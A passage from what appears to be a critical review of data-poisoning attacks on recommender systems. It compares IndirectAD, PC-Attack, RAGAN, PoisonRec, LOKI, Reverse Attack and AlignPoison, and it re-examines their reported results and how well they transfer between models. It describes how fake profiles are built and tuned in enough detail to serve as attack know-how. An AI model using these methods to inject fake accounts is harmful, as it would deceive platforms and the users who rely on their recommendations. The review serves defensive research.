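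The 2026 version of RevAdv may have been weaker than the 2020 original. On Gowalla, the original gained at least 1.78 points on WRMF at every level of popularity, while the 2026 version gained 0.16. Part of the gap must come from the switch from HR@50 to HR@20. The two studies also split the data differently, and the 2026 paper drew its targets from all venues at once. It is uncertain whether these differences explain a gap of more than tenfold. If the 2026 version was weaker, some of the improvement credited to SharpAP on Gowalla may come from comparing it with a weak baseline.

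## Attacks reported to transfer with little loss

Some attacks raise hit ratios on recommenders they were not tuned on, occasionally by as much as on the surrogate. IndirectAD links the target to another item that is easier to promote. PC-Attack needs no surrogate recommender. RAGAN is explicitly designed to transfer and writes fake reviews to go with its ratings. All three worked on several types of model, so changing the algorithm does not necessarily ruin an attack. The size of the loss is much less certain, because the experiments included almost no attacks tuned to the new recommenders for comparison.

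### Linking the target to an easier item

In *IndirectAD*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025) start from the difficulty of promoting an item to people who have no interest in it. The attacker first uses the surrogate to find a "trigger" item that is easy to promote to those people, then puts the trigger and the target together in every fake profile. The rest of each profile comes from tuning, with the loss

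$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{trigger}}$$

where each term falls as the item in question rises on users' lists, and $\alpha$, normally 0.5, sets the balance between them. A model that learns to associate the two items will tend to recommend the target to people who like the trigger.

Wang, Mao and colleagues attribute transfer to this association. The association is in the training data, and collaborative filters in general recommend items that often occur together, so a victim model could learn it without resembling the surrogate.

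WRMF was the only surrogate, and the victims were WRMF, ItemAE and Mult-VAE. The attacker saw half of each dataset, while the victims trained on all of it. The budgets were 0.1 and 0.05 per cent of the users in the attacker's half. That meant ten and five fake accounts for Amazon Books, which has 21,965 users, and three and one for ML-1M, the MovieLens film ratings. The table shows HR@20, in per cent, before and after the attack among the users the attacker wanted to reach.

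| Data | Budget | WRMF | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.1% | 0 → 1.14 | 0 → 0.76 | 0 → 0.76 |
| Books | 0.05% | 0 → 0.38 | 0 → 0.10 | 0 → 0.48 |
| Arts (Amazon craft supplies) | 0.1% | 0.011 → 0.734 | 0.014 → 0.111 | 0.052 → 0.780 |
| Arts | 0.05% | 0.013 → 0.029 | 0.017 → 0.021 | 0.076 → 0.168 |
| Steam (video games) | 0.1% | 0 → 0.83 | 0 → 0.94 | 0 → 0.94 |
| Steam | 0.05% | 0 → 0.83 | 0 → 0.24 | 0 → 0.12 |
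| ML-1M | 0.1% | 5.36 → 6.51 | 5.78 → 6.20 | 6.41 → 6.72 |
| ML-1M | 0.05% | 5.82 → 6.20 | 5.57 → 5.99 | 7.04 → 7.25 |

Mult-VAE gained at least as much as WRMF in four of the eight settings, and ItemAE did so in two. In the other settings, their gains were smaller than WRMF's, sometimes much smaller. For example, with the larger budget on Arts, WRMF gained 0.72 percentage points and ItemAE gained 0.10.

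Many of these differences amount to a few users. Every Books score is a multiple of 0.0952 per cent, which is one user in a group of 1,050. If each score is a single count of such a group, the larger budget reached 12 users on WRMF and 8 on each of the other models, while the smaller budget reached 4 on WRMF and 1 and 5 on the others. The Steam scores fit a group of 847 in the same way, so the apparent sharp drop from WRMF to Mult-VAE with the smaller budget is a drop from 7 users to 1. A clean model does not depend on the attacker's budget, yet the two clean scores for Mult-VAE on ML-1M differ by 0.63 points, which is two to three times the gain credited to the attack.

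A further test on Books, which targeted a random third of users, has finer-grained scores. With the larger budget, the attack gained 0.40 points on WRMF, 0.28 on ItemAE and 0.47 on Mult-VAE. With the smaller budget, the respective gains were 0.01, 0.02 and 0.32 points. Gains were also larger on Mult-VAE than on WRMF in the 2020 Gowalla experiment, so Mult-VAE may simply be easier to attack.

IndirectAD compares more favourably with a baseline attack by Tang and colleagues. With equal numbers of fake accounts, IndirectAD scored higher in all 24 combinations of data, budget and victim model. Wang, Mao and colleagues name ItemAE on ML-1M as an exception, but their table shows IndirectAD ahead there too, by 6.20 to 5.36 per cent with the larger budget and 5.99 to 5.57 with the smaller. On Books, the baseline's ten accounts reached one user on Mult-VAE and nobody on the other models. A few extra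 accounts were therefore not enough to affect these models, and something in how IndirectAD composes its profiles must have transferred from WRMF.

The size of IndirectAD's lead is uncertain, though. In a later test on Books, with WRMF as both surrogate and victim, the baseline reached 0.31 per cent of users, but another table in the same paper lists zero for what appears to be the same setting. With five accounts in that test, IndirectAD reached 0.19 per cent, with a reported spread of 0.05, and the baseline reached 0.15 per cent.

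The later test does support the explanation of how the attack works. When only 30 per cent of the fake profiles contained both trigger and target, the hit ratio on WRMF fell from 0.74 to 0.40 per cent. Wang, Mao and colleagues did not repeat the test on ItemAE or Mult-VAE, which would have shown whether the association between trigger and target also drives the transferred effect. They also did not tune the attack on either model, so the share of its effect that survives transfer to them is unknown.

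### An attack with no surrogate recommender

*Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents PC-Attack, which does not require the attacker to choose a surrogate. It is designed to learn from one system and attack another with different users and items. It first trains a neural network on the links between users and businesses on the review site Yelp. The network learns to describe a user or item by the pattern of links around it, regardless of which user or item it is.

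The attacker then applies the network to at most 10 per cent of the victim's data, collected around one popular item. The attacker must also know who has already clicked the target and roughly how many users and items the system has. From this, PC-Attack estimates what the vectors would look like after a successful attack, and fills the profiles with items that likely fans of the target have in common and some popular items. The idea comes from the co-visitation attack.

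Zeng and colleagues tested seven victims on three small datasets, always with 50 fake accounts and lists of 50 items. FilmTrust has 780 users, the Amazon data on car products has 2,928, and the Amazon data on tools and home improvement has 1,208. Two of the victims, CDAE and NGCF, are new here. CDAE is another autoencoder, and NGCF is the graph model from which LightGCN was derived. The table gives hit ratios, in per cent, for random profiles and for PC-Attack.

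| Victim | Car products, random | Car products, PC-Attack | FilmTrust, random | FilmTrust, PC-Attack | Tools, random | Tools, PC-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 30.7 | 92.1 | 46.7 | 49.4 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| NCF | 74.6 | 64.8 | 89.3 | 95.4 | 88.3 | 19.9 |
| LightGCN | 12.2 | 17.2 | 81.7 | 85.2 | 2.7 | 20.6 |
| NGCF | 13.9 | 10.6 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Mult-VAE | 9.7 | 15.6 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 96.7 |
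| CDAE | 22.5 | 16.9 | 59.5 | 78.1 | 41.6 | 22.8 |
| ItemAE | 31.8 | 37.9 | 48.1 | 95.4 | 23.4 | 14.9 |

Zeng and colleagues don't report hit ratios before the attack, so random profiles are the best available baseline. PC-Attack beat them in 13 of the 21 cases, twice by less than one user. On the tools data, it reached 96.7 per cent of Mult-VAE's users, but random profiles also reached nearly all of them, so the high figure doesn't show that the attack transferred well. The average item in that dataset has only 3.3 interactions, so 50 fake accounts make almost any target one of the most clicked items.

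On NCF, also with the tools data, random profiles reached 88.3 per cent of users, while PC-Attack reached 19.9 per cent. Zeng and colleagues write that PC-Attack is never far behind the best attack, which is wrong here. A version of PC-Attack with access to all the data reached 77.5 per cent, so most of the shortfall came from the attacker's limited data rather than a mismatch with NCF.

The best evidence for PC-Attack is its result on WRMF with the car-product data. It reached 92.1 per cent, compared with 92.4 for RevAdv, the 2020 attack by Tang and colleagues, which had access to all the data. Zeng and colleagues don't name RevAdv's surrogate, but if it was WRMF, RevAdv was a matched attack, and PC-Attack nearly equalled it without a surrogate and with a tenth of the data. On the other six models tested with the car-product data, RevAdv did worse than random profiles, an extreme case of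 what Xie and colleagues call overfitting to the surrogate.

PC-Attack's advantage was also concentrated on WRMF in that dataset. It beat random profiles by 61 points on WRMF and by five or six points on three other models, but did worse than random profiles on the remaining three. PC-Attack doesn't train a surrogate, but it estimates users' interest in the target from the inner product of two vectors, as WRMF does. An attack can depend on an assumption about how the victim scores items even if it doesn't train a surrogate.

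### Tuning ratings on a model that reads reviews

RAGAN, an attack by Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, uses a surrogate very unlike most of its victims. The surrogate, DeepCoNN++, predicts preferences from reviews. RAGAN generates fake ratings from the patterns in real users' profiles, and a language model writes a review for each rating. The researchers tune the generator to promote the target item on DeepCoNN++ and to make the fake profiles hard for a detector to tell from real ones.

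The victims were DeepCoNN++ itself, the older review-based model DeepCoNN, and three models that use no reviews. The table gives HR@10 in per cent on Amazon's musical-instrument data, which has 1,429 users. Fake accounts were 3 per cent of users. In the column without guidance, the attacker still tunes against the detector but not the surrogate.

| Victim | Random profiles | RAGAN without the surrogate's guidance | Full RAGAN | Points added by guidance |
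|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoNN++ (surrogate) | not tested | 43.7 | 74.4 | 30.7 |
| DeepCoNN | not tested | 30.2 | 56.2 | 26.0 |
| WRMF | 26.5 | 46.7 | 63.1 | 16.4 |
| NCF | 15.0 | 26.1 | 42.1 | 16.0 |
| LightGCN | 6.0 | 14.1 | 25.7 | 11.6 |

The last column is unusually informative because it excludes what the fake accounts would have gained without the surrogate. Tuning on DeepCoNN++ added about half as many points on WRMF and NCF as on DeepCoNN++ itself, and more than a third as many on LightGCN. On a sample of Yelp data, the fractions were lower, at 42 per cent for WRMF, 27 for NCF and 22 for LightGCN. Tuning on a review-based model evidently helps against models that don't use reviews. But part of the difference between victims may come from how easily an attack can shift each one's recommendations.

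The same applies to the two review-based models. Both had hit ratios of zero before the attack, and across three datasets and three budgets DeepCoNN's hit ratio rose by 46 to 90 per cent as much as DeepCoNN++'s. Yang and colleagues say DeepCoNN++ is more vulnerable because the attacker knows it. It might also be easier to poison whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Testing this would require an attack tuned on DeepCoNN.

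Yang and colleagues attribute much of RAGAN's transfer to the quality of the reviews. When they removed the sample reviews that guide the language model, WRMF's hit ratio on the instrument data fell from 63.1 to 55.8 per cent. WRMF doesn't use review text, so better reviews could only have helped by changing the surrogate's feedback, which in turn changed the fake ratings. That is possible, but the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

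Li and colleagues' 2016 factorisation attack, tested on the same data, transferred poorly. It beat random profiles by 12.6 points on WRMF but by only 1.4 on NCF and 2.9 on LightGCN, while RAGAN beat them by 36.6, 27.1 and 19.7 points. RAGAN was not tuned on any of these three models, so it had no advantage on WRMF from matching the target model that it could lose on the others. Still, its leads on NCF and LightGCN are far larger than a general weakness to fake accounts would explain.

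### The argument from shared co-occurrence

A single argument could explain all these successes. Collaborative filters use other people's histories to connect a user's clicks with a new item. The simplest connection is that the same people clicked both. An attacker can create this connection by adding profiles that contain both the target and items that real users like. Any model that ignored such connections would also fail to learn from real users. Chen and colleagues explained the transfer of UNAttack in much the same way.

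*CoSimRec* (2026), a study of coordinated accounts in simulated recommenders, supports part of this. On MovieLens data, with a very large injection of 25 per cent, fake profiles that connected the target to other items raised its exposure, while profiles without those items had almost no effect. This held for targets at all three levels of popularity tested. In matrix factorisation, this happens because an account that clicked only the target gives the model little information about who else might like it.

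The argument also works for models that don't appear to count shared users. Applying LightGCN's averaging rule twice gives each item the vector

$$\mathbf{e}_i^{(2)}=\sum_j\frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_i|\,|N_j|}}\Big(\sum_{u\in N_i\cap N_j}\frac{1}{|N_u|}\Big)\mathbf{e}_j^{(0)}$$

where $N_i\cap N_j$ contains the users who clicked both $i$ and $j$, and $|N_u|$ is the number of items that user $u$ clicked. The more users two items share, the more of one item's starting vector goes into the other's.

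The formula also shows why the same attack can affect LightGCN and ItemCF differently, though both rely on co-occurrence. LightGCN weights each common user by $1/|N_u|$, so a fake profile of 10 items strengthens the link between target and trigger ten times as much as one of 100 items, if the items' total clicks stay the same. ItemCF adds one shared user in either case. An attacker who tuned on ItemCF would therefore have no reason to avoid putting the two items in long profiles, and would lose much of the effect on LightGCN.

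RevAdv is evidence against the stronger claim that attacks on co-occurrence should transfer without loss. Its fake profiles also change which items occur together, since a table of clicks gives an attacker little else to change, but it lost about a third of its effect between WRMF and LightGCN in the 2026 experiments.

The range of victim models also matters. IndirectAD's three victims differ in structure, but all learn to reproduce the table of clicks. Wang, Mao and colleagues did not test neighbour-based models, graph models, or models trained to rank pairs of items, as BPR is. PC-Attack was tested on a wider range of models, and its results were much less consistent.

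An attack may succeed on a new victim by adding clicks to the target item rather than through co-occurrence. *CoSimRec* also found that coordinated accounts gained exposure under a popularity ranking, which needs only click counts. Random profiles succeeded almost completely on Mult-VAE with the tools data, probably more because of the target's 50 extra clicks than co-occurrence, since the profiles spread their other items too widely to link the target strongly to any one of them. IndirectAD's results on Books are harder to explain by extra clicks, because the baseline had as many accounts and achieved almost nothing.

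If all victim models responded to co-occurrence in the same way, a change to the fake profiles that weakened the attack on one model should weaken it by a similar proportion on the others. Zeng and colleagues' results allow a rough check, because they also attacked the car-product data after training PC-Attack on the tools data instead of Yelp. With this change, the hit ratio barely fell on WRMF (from 92.1 to 90.2 per cent) or LightGCN (from 17.2 to 16.0), but it fell from 64.8 to 36.6 per cent on NCF and dropped sharply on two autoencoders, Mult-VAE (from 15.6 to 4.7) and CDAE (from 16.9 to 3.5). The hit ratio on WRMF may have been close to its ceiling, but on LightGCN it was not. The new profiles evidently lacked something that strongly affected the autoencoders but hardly affected LightGCN.

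## Attacks that learn from the target system's own responses

An attacker who can watch what a platform recommends doesn't have to guess its algorithm. Some attacks use this feedback to score each attempt, and others to build a surrogate that imitates the platform. Both approaches have worked on many types of recommender. But the attacker usually starts again for each new target, so the results mostly show how well a method adapts and give little evidence of whether fake profiles made for one system would work on another.

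### Trial and reward

*PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent builds fake profiles one click at a time. The recommender then trains on data that includes the fake profiles, and the agent receives a reward that depends on the resulting recommendations. The agent uses this reward to adjust its policy, the rule that picks each click, and repeats the process.

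A large catalogue has too many items to try one by one, so Song and colleagues arrange them in a binary tree. The attack picks an item by making a series of left-or-right decisions, at most 14 for a catalogue of 16,000 items.

RevAdv and similar attacks need a gradient through the surrogate's training, but reinforcement learning can do without one. In a standard version, the agent adjusts the policy's parameters $\phi$ according to

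$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat X)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat X)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(\hat X)\big]$$

where $\pi_\phi(\hat X)$ is the probability that the policy produces the fake profiles $\hat X$, and $R(\hat X)$ is the reward they earn. The right-hand side contains no derivative of the recommender. The attacker only needs to see how well each attempt did, and the policy shifts towards profiles that earned high rewards, whatever algorithm produced those rewards.

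Song and colleagues tested PoisonRec on eight widely used algorithms and four real datasets, and report good attack performance on various systems with very limited knowledge of them. The results support their claim that the method can learn an effective strategy on the system it attacks, but they don't show that a strategy learned on one system works on another. PoisonRec could succeed on all eight algorithms even if each strategy it learned were useless on the other seven.

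Learning this way is slow because the system must retrain before each reward. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) estimates that retraining an online recommender once takes from a few hours to days. At one retraining a day, a thousand attempts would take nearly three years. The review *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) also lists low data efficiency and unstable learning as weaknesses of reinforcement-learning attacks. The reward may also be hard to observe. According to *Reverse Attack* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), PoisonRec needs data on how often the system recommended certain items during a given period, which attackers rarely have.

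### A simulator in place of the platform

Zhang, Li and colleagues avoid most of these costs in their attack, LOKI, by letting the agent practise on a local simulator. The attacker has every user's history but doesn't know the platform's model or when it retrains. The simulator combines the rankings of $M$ recommenders trained on the same data:

$$\text{score}(i)=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m\,\text{rank}_m(i)$$

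An item scores well if the models rank it near the top, and the weights $w_m$ determine how much each model counts. Ideally, the weights would make the simulator resemble the target system, but Zhang, Li and colleagues set the weights in the reward by hand. LOKI therefore learns mainly from its own simulator and faces the same risk of mismatch as an attack tuned on a fixed surrogate.

To avoid retraining even the simulator, LOKI estimates how much one added training example $z$ would change the score $f$ that a user gets for a target item:

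$$\Delta f\approx-\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z)$$

$N$ is the number of training examples, $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the loss around the trained parameters. The estimate suits a single small addition to the training data. But the main test added about 10,000 fake actions to a dataset of 146,000, enough for the fake actions to interact in ways that estimating each one separately does not capture.

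The agent chooses among groups of similar items, and LOKI then draws an item from the chosen group. In tests on Amazon beauty products, fake accounts amounted to 3 per cent of real users, and each took 15 actions. The tests measured the display rate, the share of target users who see the target items in their top ten. LOKI's display rate was on average more than eight times that of the better of two untuned attacks.

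The two models attacked were BPR with matrix factorisation and FPMC, which also learns which item tends to follow which. LOKI's lead was larger on FPMC, where the display rate reached 0.055. Zhang, Li and colleagues say that simpler models can't pick up LOKI's complicated patterns. For example, BPR trains on pairs of users and items, so LOKI can't gain any advantage from the order of a fake account's clicks. FPMC may also be easier to poison with any sequence of clicks.

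The experiment doesn't show how much effect LOKI loses when the simulator differs from the target, because Zhang, Li and colleagues didn't compare simulators with and without the target model or tune an attack on the target alone. They say they used a "leave-one-out strategy", which suggests that they kept the target model out of the simulator, but they also say that the simulator combined "all the methods", in which case the attack was partly tuned to the target. The abstract also lists two datasets and four models, while the results cover one dataset and two models.

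*Towards Robust Recommendation* describes a related attack, CopyAttack, which injects fake data and then uses "spy" accounts to see what the system recommends. A later version, in *Adversarial Attacks for Black-Box Recommender Systems via Copying Transferable Cross-Domain User Profiles* (2023), adds a surrogate trained on another system's data, on which the attacking agent can train before it attacks the target. This reduces the need for feedback from the target but again raises the question of how closely the surrogate resembles it.

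### Fitting a surrogate to sampled recommendations

In Reverse Attack, the attacker has neither the click data nor the algorithm. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues collect samples of what a system recommends and train a surrogate model on them. The surrogate gives each item a vector and places items near each other if the system tends to recommend them together. The attacker then works out which pairs of items need to occur together more often to promote the target items, and builds fake profiles from those pairs.

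How the surrogate measures closeness affects which systems it can imitate. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues measured the correlation between item similarities in the surrogate and those in the original recommender. With straight-line distance alone, the correlation was 0.51 for CML, which also uses distance, but only 0.19 for BPR. With the angle between vectors alone, it was 0.25 for CML and 0.55 for BPR. Combining the two measures raised it to 0.65 for CML and 0.56 for BPR. The attacker doesn't need to know the algorithm, but the surrogate has to be flexible enough to represent what the algorithm learned.

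Zhang, Yuan and colleagues fitted a new surrogate for each of nine algorithms on each of nine datasets. They measured fit as the share of the system's top-ten recommendations that the surrogate reproduced, which was above 70 per cent in every case. If a close fit were enough for a strong attack, attacks should work best on the systems with the closest fit. The table shows fit and hit ratio, both in per cent, with fake accounts at 5 per cent of users. Under the paper's formula, hit ratio is the share of places in the top-ten lists that target items occupy.

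| Algorithm | MovieLens, fit | MovieLens, hit ratio | Amazon, fit | Amazon, hit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALS (matrix factorisation) | 92.7 | 25.4 | 86.9 | 35.9 |
| SVD (matrix factorisation) | 93.6 | 25.8 | 85.1 | 43.3 |
| BPR | 95.1 | 29.8 | 88.4 | 44.6 |
| KGCN (graph) | 88.4 | 22.8 | 79.2 | 38.4 |
| NCF | 91.2 | 30.0 | 85.5 | 43.0 |
| CML | 93.2 | 30.4 | 89.5 | 51.0 |
| DCF (autoencoder) | 82.2 | 22.4 | 75.8 | 45.1 |
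| FAST (vector product) | 89.2 | 18.6 | 82.2 | 36.6 |

The top four rows use a small MovieLens set and Amazon digital music, and the bottom four use MovieLens-1M and Amazon books. For all eight algorithms, the surrogate fitted worse on the Amazon data but the attack had more effect there. Sparse data probably explains this. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues make a similar point about another pair of tests, in which the music items had about three ratings each and the films had 748.

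The correlation between fit and effect, calculated from these figures within each dataset, is 0.91 on the small MovieLens set, 0.61 on MovieLens-1M, 0.35 on digital music and 0.07 on Amazon books. The Amazon books calculation also includes an item-based recommender with a fit of 92.8 per cent and a hit ratio of 39.8. Each correlation is based on only four or five algorithms. A better fit may help a little, but it did not reliably predict how much damage the attack did.

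One reason may be that a surrogate's fit measures how well it matches the victim's current rankings, while poisoning depends on how those rankings change after the victim trains on new data. Let $F_v(X)$ be the recommendations victim $v$ makes after training on clicks $X$. A surrogate fitted to samples of $F_v(X)$ can match them perfectly and still predict $F_v(X\cup\hat X)$ badly, where $X\cup\hat X$ is the real data with the fake profiles added. For example, two systems might produce identical lists today even though one gives new accounts half the weight of old ones. LOKI assumes that recommenders with similar results are vulnerable to the same poison, and this difference would undermine that assumption too. PoisonRec's reward comes directly from $F_v(X\cup\hat X)$, so it takes more resources to obtain but is more informative.

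Zhang, Yuan and colleagues fitted surrogate models to recommendations from four live websites, Airbnb, Amazon, NetEase Music and MovieLens, and reproduced between 50 and 97 per cent of them. This shows that an outsider can imitate a site's current recommendations. It doesn't show how the site would react to fake profiles, because the researchers didn't attack the sites, for ethical reasons.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also compared Reverse Attack with two 2016 attacks by Li and colleagues, which require knowledge of both the algorithm and the data. They tested the attacks on three forms of matrix factorisation and two datasets. With fake accounts at 5 per cent of users, Reverse Attack's hit ratio was 75 to 94 per cent of the better 2016 attack's. With 1 per cent, it was 46 to 85 per cent. These results contradict the claim in the paper's introduction that Reverse Attack outperforms attacks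 that use knowledge of the algorithm and the training data. It did come close with more fake accounts, so sampled recommendations can make up for much of the missing knowledge.

None of these comparisons tested profiles made for one algorithm on another. Reverse Attack worked on all nine algorithms with the same general design, but it trained each surrogate on responses from the system it then attacked.

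### Poisoning a recommender that generates item codes

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *AlignPoison*, attack a newer kind of recommender that works like a language model. It gives each item a short code, such as 193–239–110, based on the item's description or content. To recommend an item, the model reads the codes in a user's history $H$ and generates the next code one part, or token, at a time. The probability of an item with code $c_1,\dots,c_L$ is

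$$p(i\mid H)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}p(c_t\mid c_1,\dots,c_{t-1},H)$$

After each token, the system keeps only the most probable partial codes and extends those. If a target item's first token isn't among those kept, the item can't appear in the recommendations, however probable its later tokens would have been.

AlignPoison tries to promote a target item only to users who have just interacted with a chosen popular item, the trigger. Each fake history contains a short prefix of other items, then the trigger, then the target. The attack favors prefixes whose items the clean system often recommends, and which already lead that system to rank the trigger highly. This second property, which Zhang, Duan and colleagues call decoding alignment, makes the fake history resemble a path the model is already likely to follow.

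A factor model such as WRMF computes an item's score in one step, as an inner product, without generating a code or discarding partial ones. Its training loss depends only on which items a user clicked, not on their order, so the prefix, trigger and target are simply clicks in the same profile. An attacker can choose a prefix that makes the trigger a likely next item for a generative model, but WRMF doesn't predict a next item, so the prefix can't have that effect. The profile could still have some effect on WRMF because it contains both the target and the trigger.

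The results can separate the effect of the trigger from that of the chosen prefix. The table shows how many percentage points each attack added to the target's top-ten hit ratio, relative to the clean model, for histories that end in the trigger.

| Data | Fake histories | Random items, no trigger | Random prefix and trigger | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon industrial products | 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 36.7 |
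| Amazon industrial products | 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Amazon office products | 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Amazon office products | 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens (short videos) | 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| MicroLens (short videos) | 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

On the Amazon data, most of the gain came from placing the trigger directly before the target, which needs no knowledge of how the model decodes items. Choosing the prefix added 0.4 to 16.8 points on Amazon and about 12 or 13 on MicroLens. More poison can't explain some of the variation in the results. On MicroLens, for instance, doubling the number of fake histories slightly reduced the gain from random prefixes. Zhang, Duan and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

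Choosing prefixes for decoding alignment alone may add little over choosing them at random. On office products, with 0.5 per cent fake histories, prefixes chosen only for alignment raised the top-three hit ratio by 11.2 points, compared with 10.0 for random prefixes. Prefixes chosen only for popularity raised it by 4.8 points, and prefixes chosen for both raised it by 16.6.

In the only test across models, Zhang, Duan and colleagues replaced the recommender's underlying language model, Qwen, with Llama. On MicroLens, AlignPoison's top-ten gain fell from 23.2 points with Qwen to 18.7 with Llama, while the gain from random prefixes rose from 11.3 points to 13.6. Llama was therefore not harder to poison in general, but AlignPoison's lead over random prefixes shrank from 11.9 points to 5.1. This looks like transfer loss if the prefixes came from Qwen, but if the researchers searched for new ones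 with Llama, the method simply worked less well there. They say that they repeated the evaluation, which could mean either. Both recommenders generate item codes, so the test can't show what would happen on WRMF or LightGCN.

### Why feedback ties an attack to one system

Direct feedback reflects every step between the fake clicks and the final recommendations, including those that a surrogate usually leaves out. Suppose a platform deletes every account with more than 40 clicks before training. Profiles with 41 clicks earn no reward, so an agent learns to stop at 40 without being given the rule. It adapts to the platform's scoring formula and training method in the same way. Because the attack uses no surrogate, it avoids the mismatch between surrogate and victim on that platform.

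Another platform might run the same algorithm but delete accounts with more than 30 clicks. If the agent's profiles all have 40, the attack has no effect there. The agent could not have learned about this limit from its rewards, which all came from the platform it trained on. A different scoring rule could also weaken the attack, even if no accounts were deleted. Some of the effect might survive because many recommenders respond to items that occur together, but that would be due to this similarity between the systems, not to the feedback.

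A platform can also change after the attacker has learned from it. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues tested Reverse Attack on an NCF system that kept training as new data arrived. They applied the attack in each of ten rounds, and the hit ratio stayed between 40.5 and 44.2 per cent. The test shows that repeated attacks can keep working as new data arrives, but the system ran NCF throughout, so it doesn't show whether they would work against a new algorithm or filter.

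To measure how much effect an adaptive attack loses, researchers would have to stop the learning and move the finished profiles to another algorithm. For example, they could plant profiles learned on BPR in an NCF system and calculate how much of the effect remains. The eight algorithms in PoisonRec would allow 56 such comparisons.

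## What experiments on classifiers add about models and training

An attack can fail on a new recommender because that model is hard to poison, or because the attacker tuned the fake profiles on a model too different from it. Most recommender experiments mix these causes. Two studies of classifiers, programs that sort images or files into classes, go further in separating them. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019) derives a formula for how the target model's sensitivity combines with its mismatch with the model the attacker used, and tests the formula on many pairs of models. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) re-runs published attacks while changing one part of the set-up at a time, and provides the most direct evidence on how the training pipeline affects an attack.

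### Sensitivity times alignment

The attacker in Demontis and colleagues' poisoning tests wants a classifier to make more mistakes of every kind. The attacker adds examples to the training data and can shift each one, for instance by changing the brightness of an image's pixels. Let $L_v(x)$ be the victim's loss on clean data after it has trained on the poison example $x$. (Here a higher loss means a more effective attack, the reverse of the recommender formulas.) A small shift $\delta$ changes this loss by roughly

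$$L_v(x+\delta)-L_v(x)\approx g_v^{\top}\delta$$

where $g_v$ is the gradient of $L_v$ with respect to the poison example, including the effect through training. An attacker who knew $g_v$ would shift the example in exactly that direction. An attacker with only a surrogate follows the surrogate's gradient, $g_s$, instead. If the shift can have a length of at most $\epsilon$, the attacker chooses $\delta=\epsilon\,g_s/\|g_s\|$. Putting this into the first formula gives

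$$\text{gain}\approx\epsilon\,\underbrace{\|g_v\|}_{S}\;\underbrace{\frac{g_s^{\top}g_v}{\|g_s\|\,\|g_v\|}}_{R}$$

$S$ is the victim's sensitivity, meaning how steeply its loss responds to changes in the poison, and it does not depend on the attacker's surrogate. $R$ is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. With full knowledge of the victim, $R$ is 1 and the gain is $\epsilon S$. Dividing the surrogate-based gain by $\epsilon S$ cancels the victim's sensitivity and leaves $R$, so to this approximation $R$ is the share of the attack's effect that is kept when the attacker uses a surrogate.

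Demontis and colleagues also measure how much the surrogate's loss varies with its training data:

$$V=\mathbb{E}_D\big[L_s(x)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_D\big[L_s(x)\big]^2$$

$L_s$ is the surrogate's loss, and $\mathbb{E}_D$ averages over different training sets from the same source. If $V$ is large, a poison example that works well on a surrogate trained on one set may work only moderately well on a surrogate trained on another, so the attacker risks tuning the attack to the peculiarities of one training set. Sharpness, the idea behind SharpAP, concerns shifts in the trained parameters instead.

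A case with two numbers per example shows how sensitivity and alignment work together. Suppose the surrogate's gradient is (1, 0) and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, so the attacker shifts the example by (0.1, 0). This raises the loss by 0.1 on a victim identical to the surrogate, and by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 on a victim with gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5. But an attacker who knew the second victim would have shifted the example by (0.06, 0.08) and raised the loss by 0.5. The mismatched attack therefore kept only 60 per cent of the possible effect, which equals the cosine of 0.6 between the two gradients.

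For a victim with gradient (0.3, 0.4), the gain would be just 0.03, still 60 per cent of what was available. With (−3, 4), the attack would backfire and lower the loss by 0.3. The victim with gradient (3, 4) shows how an attack on Gowalla could gain more against ItemCF than against WRMF, even if the mismatch removed a good part of the available effect, because high sensitivity can more than make up for poor alignment.

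### Poison tuned on simple and complex classifiers

Demontis and colleagues tested poisoning on two tasks. In the first, classifiers were trained on 500 images to distinguish handwritten eights from nines. In the second, they were trained on 300 images to distinguish photographs of one person from those of five others. Poison made up to 20 per cent of the training data, far more than the 1 per cent of fake accounts common in recommender studies. The researchers repeated each test ten times.

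The surrogates were four types of classifier, each in a simple and a complex version. The complex version has a weaker penalty on large parameters, so it can follow its training data more closely. A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a flat boundary, as logistic regression does, while the RBF version can have a curved one. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees. The table shows test errors on the digits, in per cent, with 20 per cent poison, for five of the thirteen victims and four of the eight surrogates.

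| Surrogate | Complex linear SVM | Simple linear SVM | Complex RBF SVM | Complex neural network | Complex random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Complex linear SVM | 29 | 6 | 15 | 12 | 5 |
| Simple linear SVM | 10 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Simple logistic regression | 40 | 26 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Complex RBF SVM | 37 | 5 | 42 | 8 | 5 |

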